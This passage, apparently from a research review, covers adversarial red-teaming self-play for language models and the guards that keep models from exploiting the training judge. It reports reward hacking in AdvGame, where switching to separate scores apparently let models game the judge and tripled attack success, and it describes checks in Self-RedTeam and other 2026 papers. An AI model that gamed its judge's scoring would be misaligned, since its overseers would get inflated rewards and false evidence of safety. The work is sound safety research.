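### Testing the guards against judge errors

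AdvGame's main protection against models exploiting the judge is to show it two answers and ask which is better, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually. Paulus and colleagues tested this by switching to separate scores. Rewards during training looked better, but the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, as judged by GPT-4o, tripled to 14.1 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit the scoring. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which they treat as a warning sign of the same problem.

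The comparison is good evidence that the guard helped in this setting. With a different learning algorithm, however, comparing answers improved safety but made the model noticeably less useful. GPT-4o may also make some of the same errors as the training judge.

Liu and colleagues checked in three ways whether Self-RedTeam's gains came only from exploiting WildGuard, the judge used in training. First, they trained with Qwen3Guard instead and kept WildGuard for evaluation. On WildGuard's own adversarial test, the attack success rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still fell from 30.3 to 15.6 per cent. Second, they used other judges to score adaptive attacks. Success rates fell in all nine combinations of model and attack, by an average of 31 per cent, though in one combination the rate fell only from 88 to 80 per cent. Third, the defender improved on tests with predefined labels. These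 results make it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting WildGuard, but an error common to all the judges could still go unnoticed.

Several papers vary the opponents or the judge. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes one side while the other learns, which resembles iterated best response and could in principle lead to the same cycles. *CoER* (2026) comes closer to using a pool of opponents, since it trains both sides against current and past opponents. It starts the attacker from attacks that had already succeeded. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker in advance, so that the defender does not dominate from the start. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, uses a larger, separate model to judge both safety and usefulness.

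A judge can also affect the variety of attacks. If it scores one kind of attack too generously, an attacker may settle on that kind whatever the defender does. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) separates this effect from the defender's adaptation by keeping the judge fixed and comparing a defender that keeps learning with one that doesn't. If the attacks narrow just as much against the unchanging defender, the defender's adaptation cannot be the main cause of the narrowing.
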